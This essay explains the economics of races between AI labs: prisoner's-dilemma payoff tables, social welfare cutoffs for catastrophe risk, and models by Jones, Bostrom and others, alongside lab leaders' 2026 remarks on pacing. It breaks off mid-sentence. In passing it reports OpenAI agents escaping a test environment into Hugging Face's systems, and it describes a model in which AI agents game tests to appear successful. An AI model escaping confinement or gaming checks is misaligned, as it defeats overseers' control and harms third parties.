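# When an AI race can still leave society better off

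## What an AI race is and why labs keep racing

An AI race is a competition among developers, usually called labs, to build advanced AI first. The best-known labs are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese developers compete with them, and the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead. Labs in a race work faster and spend less on safety than they would if they could decide together.

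That gap is a loss to the labs by their own reckoning. Everyone else may not lose, because a race may bring forward something people badly want. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The same race may also end in catastrophe, meaning an outcome that permanently destroys the value at stake for everyone. A race that runs faster than it should can therefore still leave society better off than if nobody had built the technology, or it can leave society much worse off. Economists have studied the problem mainly with formal models, which share a few parts.

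### Speed, safety and the prize

A lab has limited researchers, computers and time. It can use them to make its AI more capable, or to test and monitor the AI and find out whether it does what its developers intend. According to the Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, conceded in September 2026 that such precautions have real drawbacks and that "pacing" means accepting slower progress than a lab could otherwise make. Pacing in this sense means holding development to a speed that safety work can match.

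In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this choice as one of speed. Each of two firms picks a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and a firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate below one, so a firm at full speed always passes it eventually. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms are in danger, and the danger stays the same or grows as the gap widens. The model is a simplification, since a firm can wait for safety to improve but cannot pay to improve it.

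The prize pulls the dial towards one. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Amodei gave some support for the first half at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. According to the Forum's transcript, he said that Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025, and he tied that growth to how capable the models had become. He was speaking for his own company in the middle of a funding round, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds another incentive, the very large stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing, though OpenAI has said it will hold off this year.

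The second half of the assumption makes the race a contest, in which labs compete to be first or strongest and any improvement in one lab's odds worsens another's. In the leading example in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms split one prize according to how advanced each firm's technology is. In real markets, two labs that both improve may both earn more. The contest still matters, because a lab that falls behind loses something to its rival.

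By contrast, nobody gains what a catastrophe destroys. In both of these models, it permanently ends every firm's profits, whichever firm was ahead. Modellers describe the danger with a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate stays at 2% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, so the risk over the decade is about 18%. This is slightly below ten times 2% because a catastrophe can happen in a later year only if none has happened before.

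### Two labs, two choices

Three ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, are enough to explain why labs race. A strategy is a lab's plan of action. A best response is the strategy that gives a lab the best outcome, given what its rival is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

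The following example is an illustration. Its numbers are round ones, and nobody has estimated them from data. Two equally strong labs, A and B, each choose once between being careful and racing. If no catastrophe happens, one of them wins a prize worth 100. If a catastrophe happens, there is no prize and each lab loses 100. A lab's private payoff, which is what the lab itself expects to gain and lose, is then:

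private payoff = (1 − catastrophe risk) × chance of winning × 100 − catastrophe risk × 100

If both labs are careful, there is a 2% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each lab is equally likely to win. If winning is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth −100, each lab's expected payoff is 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 49 − 2 = 47.

If A races while B stays careful, the risk of catastrophe rises to 6%, and A's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe rises to 80%. A expects 0.94 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.06 × 100 = 75.2 − 6 = 69.2. B expects 0.94 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.06 × 100 = 18.8 − 6 = 12.8.

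If both labs race, the risk is 8% and each again has an even chance of winning. Each lab's expected payoff is 0.92 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 = 46 − 8 = 38.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 47, B 47 (risk 2%) | A 12.8, B 69.2 (risk 6%) |
| **A races** | A 69.2, B 12.8 (risk 6%) | A 38, B 38 (risk 8%) |

If A thinks B will be careful, it expects 69.2 from racing and 47 from being careful. If A thinks B will race, it expects 38 from racing and 12.8 from being careful. Racing is the best response either way, and since B faces the same figures, B races too. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium here. It is a race equilibrium, one in which labs favour speed and none gains by changing course alone. Both labs would do better if both were careful, at 47 each, but neither can bring that about alone, and each would still gain by switching to racing. Game theorists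 call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

In this version, A gains between 22.2 and 25.2 by racing, whatever probability it puts on B being careful. A would therefore want to race even if it fully believed B's promise to be careful. This result depends on the figures, because if each lab lost more than 655 in a catastrophe instead of 100, staying careful would be the best response to a careful rival. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar reversal in their models when the hazard is high enough.

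When A alone switches from careful to racing, A gains 22.2 and B loses 34.2, so together they are 12 worse off. Most of B's loss is a transfer to A. If risk stayed at 2%, moving A's odds of winning from 50% to 80% would shift 29.4 from B to A and leave their total unchanged. The total falls because racing adds four percentage points of risk, which takes 7.2 from A and 4.8 from B. B's 4.8 is an externality, a loss that one party's choice imposes on another and that the chooser has no reason to count. More specifically, it is a hazard externality, the part of the danger created by a lab's speed that falls on others.

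A knows the danger. It bears more than half of the two labs' extra expected loss, but it races anyway because it expects to gain 29.4 from better odds of winning and lose only 7.2 from the added risk. B then makes the same calculation and races too, which returns the odds to fifty-fifty and wipes out A's gain. The risk is now six percentage points higher than if neither lab had raced. Each point lowers a lab's expected payoff by 1.5 (1% of the sum of its half share of the prize and the loss of 100), so each lab's payoff falls by 9, from 47 to 38.

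### What lab heads said in 2026

The people running the labs have begun to describe their own position in terms similar to this example. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace might be good, but that it "would require some coordination". Amodei said he wished he had Hassabis's longer timeline. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He added that without chip sales to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

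In another panel, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and every country joined. "I think so," he answered, according to Transformer's newsletter article *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, which called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Neither he nor Amodei came closer to a conditional pledge at that meeting. Amodei's "I would prefer that" was agreement to a slower pace, in a different conversation, though the introduction to *Racing to Ruin* presents it as agreement with Hassabis's answer.

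Talk of a slowdown had become more concrete by autumn. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts told Fortune (2026) afterwards that no single company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. In *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, Ghaffary and Metz cited unnamed sources who said Altman told employees at a September meeting that OpenAI could pace its development, perhaps together with other labs, some of which might refuse. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis, according to Business Standard's *From AI race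 to AI brakes*, linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Amodei's plan fits the table rather well. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The second step limits the rate of progress and needs the whole industry, and the third involves agreement with authoritarian governments. A lab that feared ending up with 12.8 would divide the work this way, because it would lose little ground by taking the first step alone and could leave speed to a joint decision.

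Other evidence fits less well. Altman said that labs need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they act. CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development* reports that OpenAI had already paused much of its model development on its own for two weeks in August, to strengthen its defences after the Hugging Face attack. The pause was short, and the company had an embarrassing failure to repair. But if racing were always a lab's best response, the lab would not have paused at all unless pausing served its own interests.

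The statements should not carry much weight on their own. In the illustration, a racing lab gains 31.2 when its racing rival turns careful, so even a lab with no intention of slowing down has good reason to call for restraint. Sincere and insincere labs would both say "We would slow down if they did," and outsiders can tell them apart only when somebody proposes terms. That stage is proving difficult. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described Altman explaining to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and it predicted that getting all the frontier developers to agree would be harder than pacing itself.

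The two-lab example leaves out another reason labs give for staying in front. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company with good safety practices raises its competitors' standards, because recruits and customers start asking for the same practices elsewhere. If he is right, a careful lab that drops back may make the remaining race more dangerous, whereas in the table a lab that chooses care always lowers the risk. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and by November he was asking for speed limits set by law.

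### What an equilibrium leaves open

The race equilibrium follows from the two labs' private payoffs, so the prediction would be the same whether the rest of the world stood to gain enormously from the technology or to lose everything. That the labs would jointly prefer to slow down therefore does not yet show that anybody else should want them to. When two shops fight a price war, each would prefer that both kept prices high, but customers benefit because the shops can't manage it. Antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from escaping that sort of dilemma, which is one reason Amodei expects some forms of coordination between labs to need government support.

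Nor does it show the opposite. Unlike customers in a price war, people outside the labs share the 8% risk of losing everything. In the illustration, both labs expect a payoff of 38 even when racing and would get zero by never starting, so they are glad to take part. That 38 leaves out patients waiting for a cure and people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would ruin. Including them can make the same race good or disastrous for society, depending on how society values success and catastrophe.

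## How welfare is defined when labs and society value outcomes differently

Bringing everyone else into the calculation takes three quantities. Let p be the catastrophe risk over the period studied, B the benefit to society if the technology arrives and no catastrophe happens, and D the loss to society if one does. A world without advanced AI counts as zero. Labs are part of society, so B includes their profits and D includes their losses. Expected social welfare is then

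W = (1 − p)B − pD

Building the technology beats not building it when W is above zero, which means when (1 − p)B is larger than pD. Adding pB to both sides turns this into B > p(B + D), so the highest risk worth accepting is

p* = B / (B + D)

The acceptance cutoff depends only on the size of the loss, D, relative to the benefit, B. If D equals B, the cutoff is 50%. If D is nine times B, it is 10%, and if D is 99 times B, it is 1%.

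In the two-lab example, suppose the benefit B is 100 and the loss D is 900. The benefit equals the winner's prize, which assumes that users' gains beyond the price they pay cancel out others' losses, such as those of workers whose jobs disappear. The two labs bear 200 of the loss D, and everyone else bears 700. The last row of the table adds a more dangerous technology, for which a race carries a 15% risk.

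| | Risk | Each lab | Both labs | Everyone else | Society (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 2% | 47 | 94 | −14 | 80 |
| **Both race** | 8% | 38 | 76 | −56 | 20 |
| **Both race, more dangerous technology** | 15% | 27.5 | 55 | −105 | −50 |

Each percentage point of risk lowers expected value by 10 for society, which is 1% of B + D, and by 1.5 for a lab. A lab with an even chance of winning expects (1 − p) × 50 − p × 100, which stays positive until the risk p reaches one third, whereas society's expected value stays positive only until the risk reaches 10%. Between those two levels of risk, both labs expect to gain from the race, but society would be better off without it.

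Labs may keep racing even when the risk of catastrophe is above one third. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that with enough competitors, firms race even though reaching advanced AI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that firms "may as well participate" because a catastrophe hits them whether or not they take part. Suppose two racing labs create a 40% risk and one racing alone creates 35%. Each racer expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. A lab that quits gives up the prize and still faces its rival's 35% risk, so it expects −35. Each lab therefore keeps racing, and its willingness to race is poor evidence that the race is good even for the lab itself.

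### Three comparisons

People who disagree about whether a race is acceptable are often comparing it with different alternatives. Compared with no advanced AI, the race at 8% is good for society, because 20 is more than zero, and the race at 15% is bad. This comparison shows whether society is better off because someone started the race. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, since no single lab or government can choose a world in which nobody builds the technology.

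The planner's optimum is the combination of speed and safety that a single decision-maker would set to maximise social welfare. In the example, social welfare is 80 if both labs are careful, 40 if one races and 20 if both race, so a planner would have both be careful. The race at 8% is therefore 20 better than no AI and 60 worse than the planner's optimum, and it can correctly be called a success or a terrible waste depending on which of the two it is compared with.

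Some papers use "planner" or "coordination" more narrowly. The planner in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) counts the loss from ruin once for each of the two players. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) notes that his benchmark of coordinating labs leaves out consumers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. A finding that a race falls short of either benchmark therefore describes a loss to the competitors.

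Governments can't install a planner, so the relevant comparison for them is between the race and a feasible policy, including any losses the policy causes. Suppose a rule would cut the risk from 8% to 4%. Before those losses, welfare would be 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 900 = 60, a gain of 40 over the race. The losses would come from enforcement and, probably more important, from the benefits people miss while waiting. If they exceed 40, the rule leaves society worse off even though it halves the risk. If delay causes the only loss, it would have to shrink the benefit from 100 to about 58 before the race became the better choice.

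The same rule can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on the other. With a cost of 50, the rule leaves social welfare at 10, which is better than no AI but worse than the race at 8% risk. If the race instead carried a 15% risk, and cutting it to 4% cost 70, the rule would raise welfare from −50 to −10. It would be well worth having, but society would still have been better off if nobody had started developing AI.

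### What labs leave out of their calculations

Assuming that B equals the prize is pessimistic, because inventors usually keep little of what their inventions are worth. If the winning lab captures only a tenth of the benefit, a prize of 100 implies a B of 1,000. With D still at 900, the acceptance cutoff rises to 53%, above the one third at which the labs themselves would prefer that nobody had started. Labs would then be more reluctant to build the technology than is best for society.

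Labs would also be too slow in one respect, because they ignore what users gain from getting the technology earlier. When B is 100, careful development remains better than the 8% race unless the delay destroys more than 61% of the benefit. When B is 1,000, a delay that destroys 12% is enough to make the race better. But a large benefit that labs don't capture is still a stronger reason to have the technology than to race to it, because if careful development causes no delay, it remains better by 962 to 848.

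Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated the share of the gains from innovation that innovators captured in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He counted only profits above the normal return on an investment of similar risk. If an invention cuts the cost of a product from 100 to 80, an innovator able to keep 7% of the saving charges 81.4, earning 1.4 and leaving 18.6 to buyers. Competitors then imitate the invention or improve on it, and the innovator's share shrinks by about 20% a year, to less than 1% of the saving after ten years.

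Nordhaus inferred the 7% from how profit margins moved with productivity growth. He could not estimate the 20% from the same data, so he took it from evidence on how long firms keep renewing patents. With economic growth of 3% a year and a discount rate of 10%, the two figures imply that innovators captured about 2.2% of the present value of the social gains. His other specifications gave estimates between 1.3% and 3.3%.

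The 2.2% is an average over inventions that could not destroy the economy, so it may not apply to AI. If it did, a prize of 100 would imply a benefit of about 4,500 and a cutoff of 83%. The average also hides large differences. Nordhaus noted that drug makers appear to keep a substantial part of what their products are worth, while farming has had rapid productivity growth without matching profits. A lab that hopes to win outright hopes to keep an unusually large share. It also cares about its entire return, including the normal return that Nordhaus subtracted.

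Figures for generative AI itself point the same way but are less certain. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put American consumer surplus, the most that users would pay minus what they do pay, at about $97 billion in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had roughly $7 billion of American revenue from these tools that year. That is about 7% of the combined total, and it overstates the companies' gain because their costs aren't subtracted. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates that the surplus grew from $116 billion in July 2025 to $172 billion in March 2026. Its estimates are based on how much people said they would have to be paid to give up their chatbots for a month, and such answers tend to be higher than what people would actually pay.

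The labs' share has probably risen since 2024, given the revenue growth that Amodei described at Davos. An update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, also titled *What is generative AI worth?*, found that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026. But today's chatbots are weak evidence of what a far more capable system would be worth or who would keep the proceeds.

Other parts of a lab's calculation lead it to move too fast. When lab A races alone, its gain from better odds of winning comes from lab B, a transfer that Gan calls business stealing. Society gains nothing from this transfer because W is the same whichever lab wins. The added risk lowers W by 40, of which the two labs together bear only 12 and people who had no say bear 28.

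*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) combines the benefit a firm doesn't capture and the loss it doesn't bear in one condition. The simplest case has a single firm. If its technology is safe, the firm earns 1 and consumers gain C. If it is unsafe, society loses D, of which the firm pays L as liability. The firm deploys if the probability that the technology is unsafe is below 1/(1 + L). Society would want it to deploy if that probability is below (1 + C)/(1 + C + D), which is the same acceptance cutoff as before, with B = 1 + C.

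The firm takes too much risk when D/L is greater than 1 + C, and too little when D/L is smaller. Suppose consumers gain 3 and the firm's liability is 1, so the firm goes ahead at any risk up to 50%. If the social loss is 2, society would accept a risk of up to 67%, so the firm holds back in some cases where society would go ahead. If the social loss is 16, society would accept only up to 20%, so the firm goes ahead in some cases where society would not. The comparison gives the same result in a second version, where the firm can test the technology first or withdraw it once it proves unsafe. Because the firm can withdraw the technology, the harm in that version is milder than a catastrophe, which by definition nobody can undo.

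In the two-lab example, society's loss is nine times a lab's, but its benefit is only twice the 50 that a lab expects from an even chance at the prize, so labs are too eager. If society's benefit, B, is 1,000, it is twenty times the lab's, and labs are not eager enough. Whether private companies can be trusted to decide if advanced AI is worth building depends on these two ratios, and nobody knows either one precisely.

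Prices complicate the matter further. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies an economy of many small firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents divert some of it from useful work to merely appearing successful, for example by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Diversion across the economy raises the chance that everyone loses part of their output.

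With one sector, firms invest too much in AI because no single investor takes three effects into account. When every firm adds AI capacity, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and diversion more attractive to the agents. More diversion raises the chance of the common loss, which hurts everyone directly. The prospect of that loss also lowers the expected return on useful work, so agents divert even more.

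The result can reverse when there are two sectors. In Pinter's example, the final product needs both software and consumer devices. More AI capacity in devices increases diversion there, but it also makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, the agents in software firms return to useful work, and total diversion falls. A small charge on AI capacity can then raise or lower welfare, depending on which sector it falls on. The finding depends on the two products being hard to substitute for each other, and Pinter's firms are not racing for a prize. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a market that ignores some of the danger must build too much.

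### Races that carry no danger

A race can be wasteful even if nothing can go wrong. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) provided one of the standard models. Several identical firms each choose how much to invest. Their completion dates are random, but a firm that invests more tends to finish sooner. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize. In equilibrium, each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but the first success still comes sooner on average because more firms are trying.

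Loury found two kinds of waste, leaving aside any gap between the prize and the invention's value to society. Each firm spends too much given the number of firms in the race, because part of its gain comes from lowering the other firms' chances of winning. Too many firms also enter. If returns to spending diminish from the first dollar, another firm can always profit by entering. If a research programme must reach a certain size to be efficient, the number of entrants is limited, but firms still enter until expected profits fall to zero, and each ends up smaller than its most efficient size.

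A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows when this matters. Each lab that enters spends 20 and has an independent 50% chance of success. If several succeed, one of them is chosen at random to receive the prize of 100.

| Labs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Each lab's expected profit | Net social value if success is worth 100 | Net social value if success is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
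| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 | 480 |
| 2 | 75% | 17.5 | 35 | 710 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 9.2 | 27.5 | 815 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 3.4 | 13.8 | 857.5 |
| 5 | 96.9% | −0.6 | −3.1 | 868.8 |

Four labs enter, because a fifth would expect to lose money. If success is worth only the prize to society, two labs would have been better, and the other two mostly duplicate work. If success is worth ten times the prize to society, a fifth lab would be worthwhile, but no investor will fund it. The labs behave the same way in both cases, so whether their race is excessive depends entirely on a benefit they don't collect.

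Newer work on deployment timing also finds errors in both directions. When Choi and colleagues add a second firm to their model, the advantage of being first can make both firms deploy too early. But a firm can also learn about its own technology by watching a rival's, particularly if the two are built in similar ways. Each may then wait for the other to experiment, and too few deploy. The waiting result depends on the harm being reversible, because firms learn little of use from a rival's catastrophe.

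### Testing the definition

W adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In the first table, people outside the labs lose 14 in expectation even when both labs are careful, and society's total of 80 is positive only because the labs gain 94. A positive W means that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. They would have to pay in advance or from the proceeds of a success, because a catastrophe would leave nothing to pay with.

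One remedy is to give less weight to money that goes to people who already have a lot. If a unit gained or lost by the labs' owners counts half as much as a unit for anyone else, B falls to 50 and D to 800. The cutoff drops from 10% to 5.9%, and welfare from the race at 8% falls from 20 to −18. Benefits to users are also uneven. In the 2026 survey of chatbot users, people wanted an average of $124.50 a month to go without chatbots, but the median was $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the measured surplus.

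So far W has also given the same value to a win by either lab, but many people who defend racing care who wins. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Without a treaty, the value of a rival's victory matters a great deal. Suppose a win by lab A is worth 100 to society and a win by lab B is worth nothing, with D still at 900. W is then 31 if both labs take care, 21.2 if only A races, −26 if both race, and −35.2 if only B races.

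On these figures, society is best off if both A and B are careful, but if B races, society is better off if A races too. If a win by B is worse than about −32, society prefers A to race even when B is careful. This is the most respectable argument for racing, but it is easy to abuse, because people in B's country can make the same calculation with the names reversed. If each side uses a W that counts only its own citizens, both can conclude that racing serves "society". If W covers everyone, the argument needs some evidence that one side's victory would be worse for people in general, and each side's dislike of losing is not evidence of that.

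Future people can count in both B and D, and their effect on the cutoff depends on the alternative to building AI now. If the alternative is never building it, later generations gain from a success and lose from a catastrophe, and the cutoff stays at 10% when B and D grow in the same proportion. If the alternative is safer AI in ten years, later generations get the technology either way. B is then only the value of having it sooner, which goes mostly to people alive today, while D includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. With a B of 100 and a D of 90,000, the cutoff for the added risk from building AI now is 0.11%. Two people who care equally about the future can therefore disagree widely about a race because one of them thinks the technology can wait.

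Some people would put no limit on D at all. The cutoff then falls to zero, and W is minus infinity for any risk above zero, which makes a race with a 1% risk and a race with a 50% risk equally bad. That is a sign that the formula has stopped being useful. It has also assumed that a world without AI is safe. Suppose instead that such a world has its own probability q of an equally bad catastrophe, from a pandemic for example, and let p cover every source of catastrophe in the world with AI. Developing AI is then better if

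p < (B + qD) / (B + D)

With a q of 1% and the original figures, the cutoff rises slightly, from 10% to 10.9%. As D grows without limit, the cutoff approaches q. Even with an infinite loss, then, advanced AI can still be worthwhile, but only if it lowers the total risk of catastrophe, whatever its other benefits. For any finite loss, the benefits still count. In a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which Choi and colleagues summarise, how large those benefits can get depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty.

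## How much catastrophe risk the benefits could justify

Economists estimate the acceptance cutoff by starting from the value that governments place on reducing risks to life. American agencies value one prevented death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Someone aged 40 has roughly 40 years left, so each year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth around six times what the average person consumes in it.

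Jones's 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, later published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, used this ratio to work out how long society should run an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone.

### Growth against survival

In Jones's first model, a planner chooses the number of years, T, for which to use the AI. Consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, and the hazard rate is δ. Society survives with probability e^(−δT), and people then keep the consumption they have reached for ever. The planner maximises

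e^(−δT) × u(c)

where c is consumption at the end of the T years and u(c) is utility, a measure of how well off that consumption makes people. Death counts as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T.

Running the AI slightly longer makes people richer if they survive and makes survival less likely. The planner should continue as long as

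g > δ × v(c)

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, or u(c)/(c × u′(c)), with u′(c) the utility of a little extra consumption. In the United States today, v is about six. It rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they would give up more dollars for another year of life. The planner stops when v reaches g/δ.

Suppose the AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, with a hazard rate of 1%. The planner then stops when v reaches ten. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With today's consumption set to 1, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and v(c) equals u(c). So v reaches ten when ln c is 4, or when consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a risk of about one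 third.

Evaluating the formula at other dates shows how much the planner gains.

| Years of use | Consumption (today = 1) | Catastrophe risk | Utility if society survives | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 6 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 18% | 8 | 6.55 |
| 40 | 55 | 33% | 10 | 6.70 |
| 60 | 403 | 45% | 12 | 6.59 |
| 95 | 13,360 | 61% | 15.5 | 5.99 |

At the planner's optimum, using the AI raises expected utility by only about 12%, which is not much for a 33% chance of extinction. Stopping after 20 years secures more than three quarters of that gain at about half the risk. Continuing for 95 years eliminates the gain, so accepting a total risk of 60% is still slightly better than never using the AI.

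The result is also very sensitive to the hazard rate. At 2%, g/δ is five, which is below the threshold of six, so the planner never switches the AI on. The decision changes at a hazard rate of about 1.7%. Jones describes the two hazard rates as "completely made up", and nobody can currently estimate the true rate precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

### Why longer lives matter more than wealth

Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough extra consumption can make up for almost any risk. Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption grows, which they represent with a higher value of γ (logarithmic utility has γ = 1). When γ is 2, Jones's utility function becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Doubling today's consumption adds 0.5, doubling it again adds 0.25, and no amount of consumption can raise utility to 7. The planner then stops after 4.5 years, when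 consumption is 57% higher and the cumulative risk is 4%. When γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a cumulative risk of about 2%.

The ceiling applies even to infinite wealth. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7. The benefit is 1 and the loss from extinction is 6, so the acceptance cutoff is 1/7, or about 14%. But the economy would also grow without AI. In Jones's second model, ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain after discounting, so the cutoff falls to 7%.

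The second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk of catastrophe, taken when society adopts the AI. In this model, AI can also reduce ordinary deaths. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. In the optimistic case, AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable risks.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
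|---|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic)** | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| **γ = 3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the middle row, discounted utility adds up to 325 per person without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth, and 458 with 10% growth and longer lives. The cutoffs are therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or about 4.9%, and 1 − 325/458, or about 29%. Longer lives can offset a much larger risk of death because additional years don't lose value as additional consumption does. Once lives are longer, replacing 10% growth with infinite wealth barely changes the cutoff. Unless utility is close to logarithmic, greater wealth alone can't justify a risk above a few per cent, so the case for taking one has to depend on medical advances that lengthen lives.

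Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so Jones expects them to accept a higher risk of catastrophe than richer people would.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff falls towards zero as discounting disappears, because an endless future is at stake and consumption can only improve it by a limited amount. If AI halves mortality, less discounting raises the cutoff, to 91% in one of Jones's examples with a γ of 2. Part of that increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, which makes the population grow faster for ever when fewer people die. In a simpler case from Jones, the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the length of each life then doubles total welfare, and a planner would accept a risk of up to 50%.

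Neither of these models lets the planner make the AI safer first. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024) added optional pauses. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden reported that pausing can be optimal.

### Paying to reduce the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that somebody will build the AI and calculates how much society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP in 2020 by cutting back economic activity in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount to give up.

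In the model, a catastrophe can happen once, at the end of a ten-year period. The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything. No amount of money can remove half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. A person's remaining life is worth 180 years of average consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

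Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones starts with deliberately low figures: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180. Multiplied together, they give 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, optimal spending to reduce the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population. Jones then drew the uncertain figures at random ten million times, with initial risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these draws. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce. With initial risks of up to 10%, the average was 20.7%.

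These percentages appear too high by the paper's valuation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values people's remaining life after those ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The equation seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of a single year.

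When all ten years are counted, the best amount to spend on safety in the baseline case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. An initial risk of 5% would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a risk of 10% would justify 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Heavy spending is therefore still justified if the risk is several per cent and safety spending works about as well as Jones assumes. No one has yet measured how well it works.

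### Counting only people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most permissive figures. Bostrom is a philosopher known for warning about human extinction, but this paper deliberately takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing.

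Bostrom takes the average person to have 40 years left. If everyone instead kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now rather than never therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

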